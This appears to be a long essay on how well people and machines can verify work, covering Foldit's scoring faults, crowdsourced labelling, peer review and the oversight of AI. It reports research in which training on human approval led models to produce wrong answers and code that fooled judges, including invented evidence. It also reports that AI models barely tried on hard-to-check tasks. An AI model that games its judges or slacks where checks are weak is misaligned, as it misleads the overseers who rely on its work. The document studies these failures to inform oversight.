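Cooper and colleagues tested the players on ten proteins. While the puzzles ran, public databases did not contain the structures of these proteins or their close relatives, so nobody could look up the answers. When the laboratory structures came out, the researchers compared each one with the players' top-scoring model and with the top-scoring model from Rosetta's automated search, which had started from the same material.

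They measured the error as a root-mean-square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between corresponding backbone atoms when the model is laid over the true structure. The unit is the angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 angstroms apart.

| Puzzle | Amino acids | Players' error (angstroms) | Rosetta's error (angstroms) |
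|---|---|---|---|
| 986875 | 99 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 986698 | 102 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 986836 | 136 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 987088 | 116 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 987162 | 158 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 987076 | 81 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 986629 | 135 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 987145 | 105 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 986844 | 36 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 986961 | 118 | 10.6 | 5.7 |

The players beat Rosetta on the first five puzzles and roughly matched it on the next three. Rosetta came closer on the last two, but Cooper and colleagues considered both its models and the players' basically incorrect. One of the players' five wins is less impressive than it sounds, because their model for puzzle 986836 corrected a misplaced coil but was still off by 5.7 angstroms, the same error as the Rosetta model that the researchers dismissed in puzzle 986961.

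Puzzle 986875 was the players' clearest success. The starting model had two neighbouring strands in each other's places. To swap them, a player had to pull much of the protein apart, which made the score worse, and then put it back together. Only 8 percent of players managed it. Rosetta's search also tried some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was high, and its final model was slightly further from the true structure than the starting model. The players were using the same score, but they could see that a temporary loss might lead to a better shape. Even here, their top-scoring model was 1.4 angstroms from the true structure, while their most accurate one was within 1.1 angstroms.

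In puzzle 986961, the players' top-scoring model had the wrong fold. The leader board could not have shown this, because a model ranks first in every puzzle whether or not it is correct. Once the true structure is known, researchers can calculate its Rosetta energy to find out what went wrong. If the true structure scores better than the winning model, the players failed to find it, but if it scores worse, the scoring method is at fault.

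### A model that had to fit the X-ray data

The best-known Foldit result concerns a protease, an enzyme from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Scientists had crystals of the enzyme but had failed for more than a decade to work out its structure. When X-rays pass through a crystal, they scatter into thousands of spots. Locating the atoms requires both the brightness of each spot and its phase, which describes how the waves line up, but detectors record only the brightness. Crystallographers can estimate the missing phases from a model of roughly the right shape, but all their models of this enzyme were too inaccurate.

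*Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) describes how Foldit players worked on the problem for three weeks, starting from ten rough models based on NMR measurements. On a team called the Contenders, one player improved the strands, another improved the core, and a third tucked in a loop. The researchers then used a program to test how well the top-scoring models accounted for the X-ray spots, and several of the team's models passed. Within hours, standard software showed that the solution was almost certainly correct, and the researchers finished the structure a few days later.

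This was a much stronger test than the Foldit score, because the X-ray data came from the real enzyme and did not depend on Rosetta's scoring of shapes. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011), in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*, also guarded against fitting their model to noise in the measurements. They set aside 5 percent of the spots and adjusted the model using only the rest. The final structure's predictions were off by about 17 percent on the data used for fitting and 21 percent on the data set aside. Atoms placed at random would typically give an error of about 59 percent. These figures are for the structure that the crystallographers finished from the players' model, which was a good enough starting point to make that possible.

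Gilski and colleagues report that the players generated more than a million models. The Foldit score only had to rank a usable model near the top, because the X-ray test could then identify it.

Raising the score sometimes made the models worse. Khatib and colleagues also entered Foldit players in CASP9, the 2010 round of an international contest in structure prediction. For proteins with known relatives, the players did worse than the best methods, partly because their long efforts to lower the energy pushed the outer parts of the chain away from the shapes seen in those relatives. But in another case, Rosetta's server produced a very accurate model but ranked it fourth of five, and a Foldit team picked it out and improved it until it was the best from any group.

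### How players found faults in the score

Foldit moved on from predicting the shapes of existing proteins to designing new ones. Players got a stretched-out chain of 60 to 100 amino acids and had seven days to choose both a shape and a sequence that would fold into it. *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues, 2019) reports that when only the Rosetta energy counted, most of the top-scoring designs were long, extended coils with no core, which were unlikely to hold a single stable shape. A designed protein folds reliably only if every other shape of the same chain has higher energy, but the score measured only the energy of the shape the player had chosen.

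The scientists responded with three rules. A minimum share of the protein, for example 30 percent, had to be buried in its interior. Players could not use two of the smallest amino acids in coils and strands. Large amino acids lost points if they had too little contact with the rest of the protein. The energies of the top designs got worse, but the designs now looked like compact proteins. The researchers made 12 of them in the laboratory, and six folded.

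Players then built almost nothing but bundles of coils, because those scored best. The scientists limited coils to half of the protein, and players produced mixed designs that looked like the work of experts. Most of these failed in the laboratory. In *Protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), Brian Koepnick and Ian Haydon recall that in February 2015 they announced the first mixed designs chosen for testing, then had no further news for two years. The clue eventually came from players, who noticed a discrepancy in some of the design tools. Rosetta was underestimating the energy of strained, unnatural bends in the chain. Experts had not run into the fault because they usually built their designs from pieces of natural proteins, which rarely contain such bends.

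By the definition used earlier, this was reward hacking, though the players weren't cheating. The aim of the game was to get a high score, and some of the easiest points came from mistakes in Rosetta's energy calculation. The scientists increased the penalty for strained bends, restricted players to 19 natural types of turn, and gave them better tools. The number of mixed designs that folded as intended rose from 4 of 37 (11 percent) before these changes to 46 of 97 (47 percent) afterwards. Because several things changed at once and the players had also had more practice, we can't credit the whole improvement to the corrected energy calculation.

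Of the 146 designs tested across the study, 56 (38 percent) were well folded. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (2026) finds a rate of 43 percent across 11 design studies, so the players did about as well as is usual in the field. The researchers counted a design as well folded if bacteria could make the protein, it dissolved without clumping, and it had about the right mix of coils and strands. This is a weaker test than checking that every part is in the right place, which the researchers did for four designs. Those four structures came within 0.9 to 1.7 angstroms of the players' models.

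Before laboratory testing, the researchers also gave Rosetta only the sequence of each selected design and had it predict the shape. They rejected the design if the search never came near the intended shape or found another with similar or lower energy. This partly made up for the score's failure to consider alternative shapes, but it needed so much computing that volunteers' machines had to share the work. Like the score, it relied on Rosetta, so it could have shared some of the score's faults. Pan and Kortemme (2021), in *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, put the number of models the players made at more than ten million. The laboratory therefore tested about one in 70,000, and the rest were judged only by checks that took less work.

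### Correcting the score with laboratory results

Rosetta had other faults besides the strained bends. In *Using experimental results of protein design to guide biomolecular energy-function development*, Haddox, Rocklin and colleagues (2026) studied 21 very small proteins that earlier researchers had designed with Rosetta. They chose designs that the software had predicted would be stable but that were unstable in the laboratory, and measured how changing each amino acid to every alternative affected stability. About 1 percent of some 16,000 changes made a design much more stable.

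Some of these changes replaced a large amino acid in the core with a smaller one, which was surprising because a bigger core usually helps a protein hold together. The researchers found that the original designs had clashes, where atoms were packed too tightly, and that Rosetta penalised these too little. For other Rosetta designs, the measured structures had about 30 percent fewer clashes than the designs themselves.

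The first attempts to adjust the energy formula to match the laboratory results produced improvements that didn't carry over well to new data. Haddox and colleagues instead used the failed designs to identify the fault, found the same fault in a large set of precisely measured natural proteins, and adjusted the formula using those proteins. This largely removed the excess clashes when Rosetta refined known structures, without worsening Rosetta's performance on other tests. Laboratory results can therefore improve a fast score, but a few hundred failures may not be enough to correct it directly, and someone may first have to understand why the designs failed.

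### Drug molecules

Scientists have since extended the game to small molecules that might become drugs. In *Drugit*, Scott, Smethurst and colleagues (2025) asked players to design molecules that attach to VHL, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. A useful drug also has to dissolve, pass into cells and stay there, so the score combined the estimated binding energy with bonuses and penalties for other properties. The first round had no penalty for repelling water, and players submitted molecules that repelled it far too strongly. A new penalty fixed this in the next round.

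Even with these additions, the score was not enough to decide which molecules to make. Players submitted about 6,500 compounds. Automatic filters cut them to 1,073, and further calculations and chemists' judgment reduced the list to 19. The chemists also altered many of the molecules, for example to make them easier to produce.

One of the compounds the chemists made clearly attached to VHL in several tests. It binds weakly, needing a concentration of about 182 micromolar to occupy half the VHL, while many drugs need less than a thousandth of that to occupy half of their target. A crystal structure showed that the molecule sat in the protein much as the player had planned, although the arrangement of atoms at one point was the mirror image of the one in the design. Scott and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems fair. It is weak evidence that players can design drugs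 without experts, because experts did so much of the selecting and adjusting.

### Foldit since AlphaFold

AI has largely taken over Foldit's original task, predicting the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict many of them accurately, and *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that a newer system, ESMFold2, has produced a still larger atlas of proteins. Foldit players now also repair structures that scientists have measured. Scientists judge predictions against measured structures, but people have to interpret the measurements, and they make mistakes. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) cites an estimate that about 85 percent of published protein crystal structures contain noticeable errors. In the contest it describes, a team of Foldit players built a more accurate structure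 than trained crystallographers did.

In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025), Petrides, Joosten and colleagues gave players 58 poor-quality structures along with maps of the X-ray data. The score rewarded both a physically plausible shape and a good fit to the map. The researchers then ran the original structures and the players' versions through the same automatic repair software. The players' versions came out better on an overall measure of plausibility in 43 of the 58 cases.

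The fit to X-ray data that had been set aside changed significantly in only eight cases, four for the better and four for the worse, and showed no clear gain on average. This is a more independent test than the plausibility measure, which checks for things like clashing atoms. The Foldit score already penalises those, so a gain in plausibility is to be expected. Petrides and colleagues now compare both versions with the X-ray data before choosing one for their public database, which gives up some of the gains in plausibility.

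### Proteins designed by AI

General-purpose AI models can now do design work much like that of Foldit's players. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory tests of small proteins meant to attach to five human target proteins. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), 35 of 322 designs succeeded, or about 11 percent. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), says that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. It adds that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19 percent.

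These rates can't be compared directly with the 38 percent in Foldit's design study, because a binding protein has to fold and also attach to its target. But an 11 percent success rate is useful when laboratory tests can identify the successes, and these tests found at least one binder for every target. All 322 of OpenAI's designs had passed a computer screening, and without the laboratory tests OpenAI would have had no way of knowing that about nine in ten would show no binding.

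### Checking volunteers without a score

Other crowdsourcing tasks have no measure like Foldit's energy score for checking answers. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University presented the ESP Game in 2004 as a way to label pictures on the web. The game paired two strangers at random and showed them the same picture. Each typed words until they had one in common, and the game recorded that word as a label. The players could not communicate, so the easiest way to agree was to describe the picture. Once a label was established, the game banned it for that picture so later pairs had to find new ones.

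Checking that "dog" fits a photograph takes about as much effort as thinking of the word, so this method has the second player repeat the task rather than relying on verification being easier than solving. The players' agreement is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each player independently gets 10 percent of pictures wrong and picks a wrong word at random from 100 possibilities. They will then agree on a wrong word for about one picture in 10,000. But if misleading pictures lead both players to the same wrong word, they could agree on it for as many as one picture in ten.

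Players can also agree without learning much from the picture. In 2008, Ingmar Weber, Stephen Robertson and Milan Vojnović described a program that played the ESP Game without using the images. It guessed likely words from the labels a picture already had, and agreed with a human partner on 69 percent of images. Such guesses may often be right, since a picture labelled "beach" and "sand" probably does show the sea, but they add little that a computer couldn't infer from the existing labels.

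Projects can also mix questions with known answers into the work without telling the volunteers which ones they are. The early version of reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated programs, showed people two distorted words. The system already had the correct answer for one of them, while the other came from a scanned book or newspaper and still needed to be transcribed. If someone typed the known word correctly, the system gave some weight to their reading of the unknown one and compared it with other people's.

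The number of questions with known answers and the pass mark determine how well this works. Suppose a worker answers ten hidden test questions, each with four options. If the pass mark is ten, someone who guesses every time has about a one in a million chance of passing, but a careful worker who is right 90 percent of the time fails about two times in three. If the pass mark is eight, the careful worker passes 93 percent of the time, and the guesser passes about once in 2,400 tries.

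A project that tests workers with hidden questions has to assume that they do equally well on the rest. This assumption fails if the other questions are harder, or if workers can recognise the test questions and take care only with those. Someone also has to know the answers to the test questions in advance, although statistical methods can instead estimate workers' accuracy from how often they agree with each other.

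### What a task given to an AI may lack

Foldit could use an unreliable score partly because one success was often enough. Crystallographers needed only one usable model of the protease, and the million or so others did little harm. By contrast, when an AI system manages a power grid or writes security software, people rely on all of its work, and a single bad result can do serious damage. Picking the best of many attempts helps much less in such cases unless there is also a way to confirm that the chosen one is safe.

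Players also could not influence the laboratory tests. A player could gain points from a strained bend that Rosetta scored too generously, but this would not make the real protein fold. When a person judges an AI's report, the report can influence the judgment. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training an AI on human approval led raters to make more mistakes. For work such as long-term policy advice, people may be able to measure the outcome only after they have acted on the advice, or never.

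Baker's team also had time to correct the score. A failed design wasted some laboratory work but harmed nobody, so the researchers could spend two years finding out why the mixed designs didn't fold. Developers who train an AI on a faulty score may deploy the system long before they discover the fault.

The methods for checking labels have problems when AI does the labelling. Two copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. A capable model may also recognise a test question. If a task also has no reliable score or later measurement, people have to judge the work themselves.

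## How well do people judge work they could not have produced?

People who review work do better than chance, but they miss many errors, and they do worse when training has shaped the work to win their approval. This matters for step 3 of the argument for supervising AI, which holds that people can correctly judge work that AI does better than they do. Most measurements come from experts who reviewed their peers' work and could have produced similar work themselves. People supervising an AI that outperforms them would know less about the task, so they would probably do worse than these results suggest.

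### Two committees, one paper

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that judging research is easier than doing it, based partly on evidence from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Two committees reviewing the same papers still agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept them.

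*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which conference organisers gave each of 882 papers to two separate committees without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 percent.

Because the conference rejects most papers, two committees would often agree even if they decided at random. If each accepted 22.7 percent of papers, as the real committees did, they would both accept about 5 percent and both reject about 60 percent, and so agree on 64.9 percent by chance. The real committees agreed on 77 percent, which is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

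That may slightly overstate agreement, because it treats the committees as agreeing on 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. On the other 764 papers, the committees agreed 73 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent expected by chance. But many of the withdrawn papers had probably done badly with both committees, so leaving them out may understate agreement.

Leike also cites the two committees' 94 percent agreement on which papers deserved a talk or a special mention. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and only three were on both lists. Since each committee did not choose about 97 percent of the papers, random choices would also have produced about 94 percent agreement.

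Some of the disagreement is harmless. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48 percent of their answers. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

### Agreement and correctness

If two committees give opposite verdicts on a question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 23 percent of papers would therefore mean an average error rate of at least 11.5 percent. The error rate could be higher, because both committees can also be wrong when they agree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree without being correct.

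Cortes and Lawrence ran the first version of the experiment in 2014, when the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. After correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, they estimate that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Seven years later, they compared the scores with each paper's citation count. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers and a weak correlation (0.22) among rejected papers. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. However, citations are a rough measure of quality, and any correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high.

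### Planted errors

Researchers can test reviewers by adding errors to a paper and counting how many the reviewers find. In one trial, researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages between about 2.6 and 3.0, depending on the paper.

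Other trials had similar results. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68 percent of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions. Training reviewers has helped little, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). By comparison, the best AI system in Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, though Litvak did not count false alarms.

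These trials may understate what the human reviewers could do. Someone who finds two fatal flaws has enough reason to recommend rejection and may stop looking. Stopping early is reasonable for a journal, but a supervisor who wants to fix the work and use it needs to know about the other errors.

If each reviewer found 30 percent of the errors independently, three would find about 66 percent between them, and it would take seven to find more than 90 percent. In practice, extra reviewers probably add less, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

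Human reviewers tend to notice different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the first one's points. Even among the criticisms from each paper's top-rated human reviewer, only 48 percent were correct, significant and well supported. The scientists spent 469 hours judging the criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, so checking reviews also takes a lot of expert time.

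### Proofs written by AI

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 resulting proofs, with two or three experts on each. They often found that the AI had worked through the routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some proofs called a crucial step standard without justifying it, or cited papers that did not contain the result. A reader who took the careful routine steps as a sign of quality would have trusted these proofs too much.

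A wrong proof can take a long time to reject. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the evaluation in the project's third round, in October 2026, includes the burden of reading incorrect proofs.

Review can also miss mistakes in important work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that its checking program found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI mathematics preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, but experts confirmed them once the program pointed them out. This supports Christiano's view that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. The mistakes were in the written arguments, and the main conclusions survived correction.

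*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) covers another OpenAI collection. It identifies no unresolved, confirmed substantive error in the main results, but notes that people have not independently reconstructed every informal proof. Computer-checked versions reduce the need for such reconstruction, but few other kinds of work have them.

### How long checking takes

Reviewers spent 12 hours on work that took 1,000 hours to write, or about 1 percent as long, but checking it properly may take much longer.

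*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, asked experts in each occupation to compare finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. If they had guessed which of two pieces was better, they would have agreed about half the time.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates from GDPval's figures that if an expert reviews every output, review limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, even if every output is perfect. Reviewing therefore takes more than a quarter as long as doing the work. GDPval estimated the speedup at between 1.12 and 1.39 times when the time to redo work that fails review is included. Newer models fail less often, but a better model does not by itself raise the 3.6 limit if experts keep reviewing everything as thoroughly.

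Programmers have also spent time on AI output they then threw away. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before solving it without. These tools are now out of date. The developers were experts who could have written the code themselves, and someone who couldn't would probably have taken longer to reject the bad suggestions or have accepted more of them.

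### Judges misled by training

In most of these studies, nobody had optimised the work to get past the reviewer. Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model's training does optimise for that. They hired 35 people to judge the model's answers to questions about long passages, and ten students to judge its programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers knew the right answers, and compared verdicts on 250 questions for each task before and after training the model on a stand-in for human approval.

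For the passages, one stand-in was a model of careful judgments people made without time limits, and the other was a model of preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI outputs. For the programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and stand-in for approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
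|---|---|---|
| Passages, careful judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each question about a passage had two possible answers. After training on the careful judgments, the judges chose the wrong one more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The judges put in no less effort after the model was trained. For programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's wrong programs had become harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. Its wrong answers about passages had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When the researchers instead trained the model on actual correctness, its wrong outputs misled the judges far less often.

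The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were tight. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so the judges had little chance to check the model's argument against the whole text. The experiment didn't test how they would have done with an afternoon for each question, but developers who need thousands of judgments can't allow that much time.

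### Fluency, expertise and trust

An explanation can make an answer easier to judge, but it works as a certificate only if the reader checks it. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) warns that people often treat fluent writing, or the mere presence of an explanation, as a sign of competence. A step-by-step explanation helps when it is right, but can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Osano distinguishes limited checks that take little effort from checks that require nearly as much competence as producing the work. For example, a student can check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually easier than integrating. But to judge whether a model of an epidemic leaves out something important, the student needs to know a good deal about modelling epidemics.

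Omissions are particularly hard to notice. Writing about AI in policing, Relins and Birks (*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, 2026) point out that an AI-written analysis can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because it can leave out evidence or give some of it too much weight. Checking each sentence would not reveal this. AI reviewers miss omissions too. Seven of Litvak's 100 planted errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions.

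People may also check too little because they trust the AI too much. Lijo models a worker who looks for errors in AI drafts and weighs the time spent against the cost of missing one. The best checking time is

minutes of checking = k × ln(error rate / threshold)

Here k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error when there is one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The threshold is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. It equals k divided by the extra minutes lost when an error is missed instead of repaired at once. Suppose k is 5, a missed error loses 600 minutes, and a repair takes 10. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If 10 percent of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes, and about 0.85 percent of drafts will still go out with an error. If a better AI reduces the error rate to 2 percent, the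 worker should check each draft for only about four minutes, and the same 0.85 percent will go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves time but doesn't make the final work more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold.

Now suppose the worker believes the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time when it is really wrong 10 percent of the time. The worker checks for less than a minute, and about 8.5 percent of the drafts go out with an error. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors produce a net loss of more than 33 minutes. Lijo's experiment is not direct evidence about people, but an AI reviewer given a falsely low error rate in that experiment also checked less and missed more.

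In one study that Lijo discusses, business consultants using AI on a task it handled badly were faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, but they may also have had too little at stake to check its work carefully.

k is fixed in the model, but training that makes errors harder to notice, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, would increase it. Doubling k doubles the threshold, so twice as many errors would get through even if the worker knew exactly how often the AI was wrong.

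### AI that out-persuades experts

AI's persuasiveness matters when a judge's decision depends on an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had prepared and could win cash prizes, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did.

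The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Persuading someone about a policy is different from getting a wrong answer past a reviewer. The policy questions had no correct answers, and an argument can persuade people because it is good. The participants were not trying to find errors and had little reason to look anything up. The effects also faded, and the effect of AI shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

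In the experiment, listeners' sense that a speaker had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Supervisors who read an AI's case for its own work without checking the claims might be no better at noticing false ones. Requiring a short case with few claims might help, because supervisors could then check each one, but the experiment did not test this.

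### Expert attention is scarce

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human capacity to verify work will limit how much value the economy gets from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms have an incentive to use the unchecked work because they keep the savings while other people bear some of the risk.

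They also expect experts to become scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine versions of it, so automating junior jobs may leave fewer experts later. Current experts also have reason to turn what they know into training data, which helps AI replace them. All this comes from an economic model, which doesn't measure how quickly the shortage will grow.

Peer review already shows signs of strain. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis that flagged 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at one 2026 machine-learning conference as entirely AI-generated. But yearly submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and the conference kept up by recruiting thousands of reviewers, with no sign in Beygelzimer and colleagues' findings that its decisions had become less consistent.

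Recruiting more people to check work can't keep up indefinitely with output that grows with computing power. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct. Since nobody knows which one is wrong, mathematicians can't safely build on any of them without checking it. The essay describes ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof, as preferable.

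### Making better use of limited time

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an online post, argues that people could usually understand any one of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on it, but that the AI will probably take too many actions for them to do so each time. It says people too often imagine AI doing things that no human could ever understand. On this view, the question for oversight is how well people can judge an AI's actions in a given amount of time. A method that halves the time needed for a good judgment is useful even if it never makes the hardest cases checkable.

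On this view, it matters how reviewers divide their time. A team with 100 hours to review 1,000 actions could spend six minutes on each, or two hours on each of 50 chosen at random. Six minutes may be enough to catch obvious faults but not subtle ones. If 2 percent of the actions have a subtle fault that a two-hour review would reveal, the random sample has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and the team would then know to investigate further. But if only one of the 1,000 actions is dangerous, the sample has a 95 percent chance of missing it.

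A sample can also help a team decide how far to trust an AI. In Lijo's example, a worker would need 352 drafts in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below the 0.85 percent threshold. This works only if the audits are reliable and the later tasks are similar to the sampled ones.

The post's argument is convincing for many everyday tasks, such as reviewing a change to a program, where more time usually leads to a better judgment. The post acknowledges that some actions could be too subtle to check even with a project's whole budget. Extra time helps less if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to use it, and the available experiments provide little evidence of how far extra time can make up for missing expertise.

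## What can a machine verify, and what does a passed test leave out?

A machine can verify any requirement that people have written down exactly, such as a theorem in a formal language or the output a program should give for a given input. It cannot check that the requirement is the one they meant, so a passed test leaves out everything they forgot or could not specify. These omissions matter more when developers train an AI on the test, because training rewards any way of passing it. This affects step 4 of the argument for supervising AI, which holds that training on judgments leads to AI that works as people intended.

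### Training on verifiable rewards

When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human rankings, a reward model supplied the score. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can often work out the score instead. Developers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and it runs as a loop:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts at it.
2. A program scores each attempt. It may compare the final answer with an answer key, run code against a set of tests, or send a proof to a proof checker.
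3. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The loop starts again with another problem.

One common version compares each attempt with the average score for its problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, they are all average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Nobody has to show the model how to solve anything, but it has to succeed sometimes by itself.

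In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) argue that most of the recent progress in language models comes from reinforcement learning on their reasoning. They find that the gains are largest in mathematics, programming and formal proof, where sound checks are easy to run.

### Wei's verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law", that more verifiable tasks are easier to train AI on, is a general version of this observation. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense:

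1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank many solutions to the same problem, and doesn't just pass or fail them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. In one problem, it searched for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A program can quickly check whether the eleven overlap or stick out, and rank the valid arrangements by the size of the outer hexagon. Wei calls the method a clever form of guess-and-check. Unlike the training loop above, it only has to do well on one problem, so an arrangement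 that beats all earlier ones is valuable even if the system learned nothing that would help with other problems.

The evidence for the law is limited because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far, but also that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular.

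A task can be easy to verify and still be too hard to solve. Factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes remains out of reach, although the answer is easy to check. Wrong guesses also provide little signal for training, because checking them doesn't show how close they were. The law allows for this by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve", but this makes it hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that an unsolved task was impossible.

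A task doesn't have to be machine-verifiable for training to work, either. Training on human rankings made GPT-3 much better at following instructions, although the raters often disagreed. But verifiability does seem to help a lot. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 barely seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks that were very hard to check. This is one person's experience, based on extensive work with both models, but it fits the pattern that Reddy and Karmakar describe.

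### How Lean checks a proof

Machines are most reliable at verifying mathematical proofs. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Suppose a proof uses the rule that every multiple of 4 is even to conclude that 12 is even. The kernel accepts this step only if the proof also establishes that 12 is a multiple of 4. That fact must in turn follow from earlier ones, and so on down to a few axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof or how persuasive it looks.

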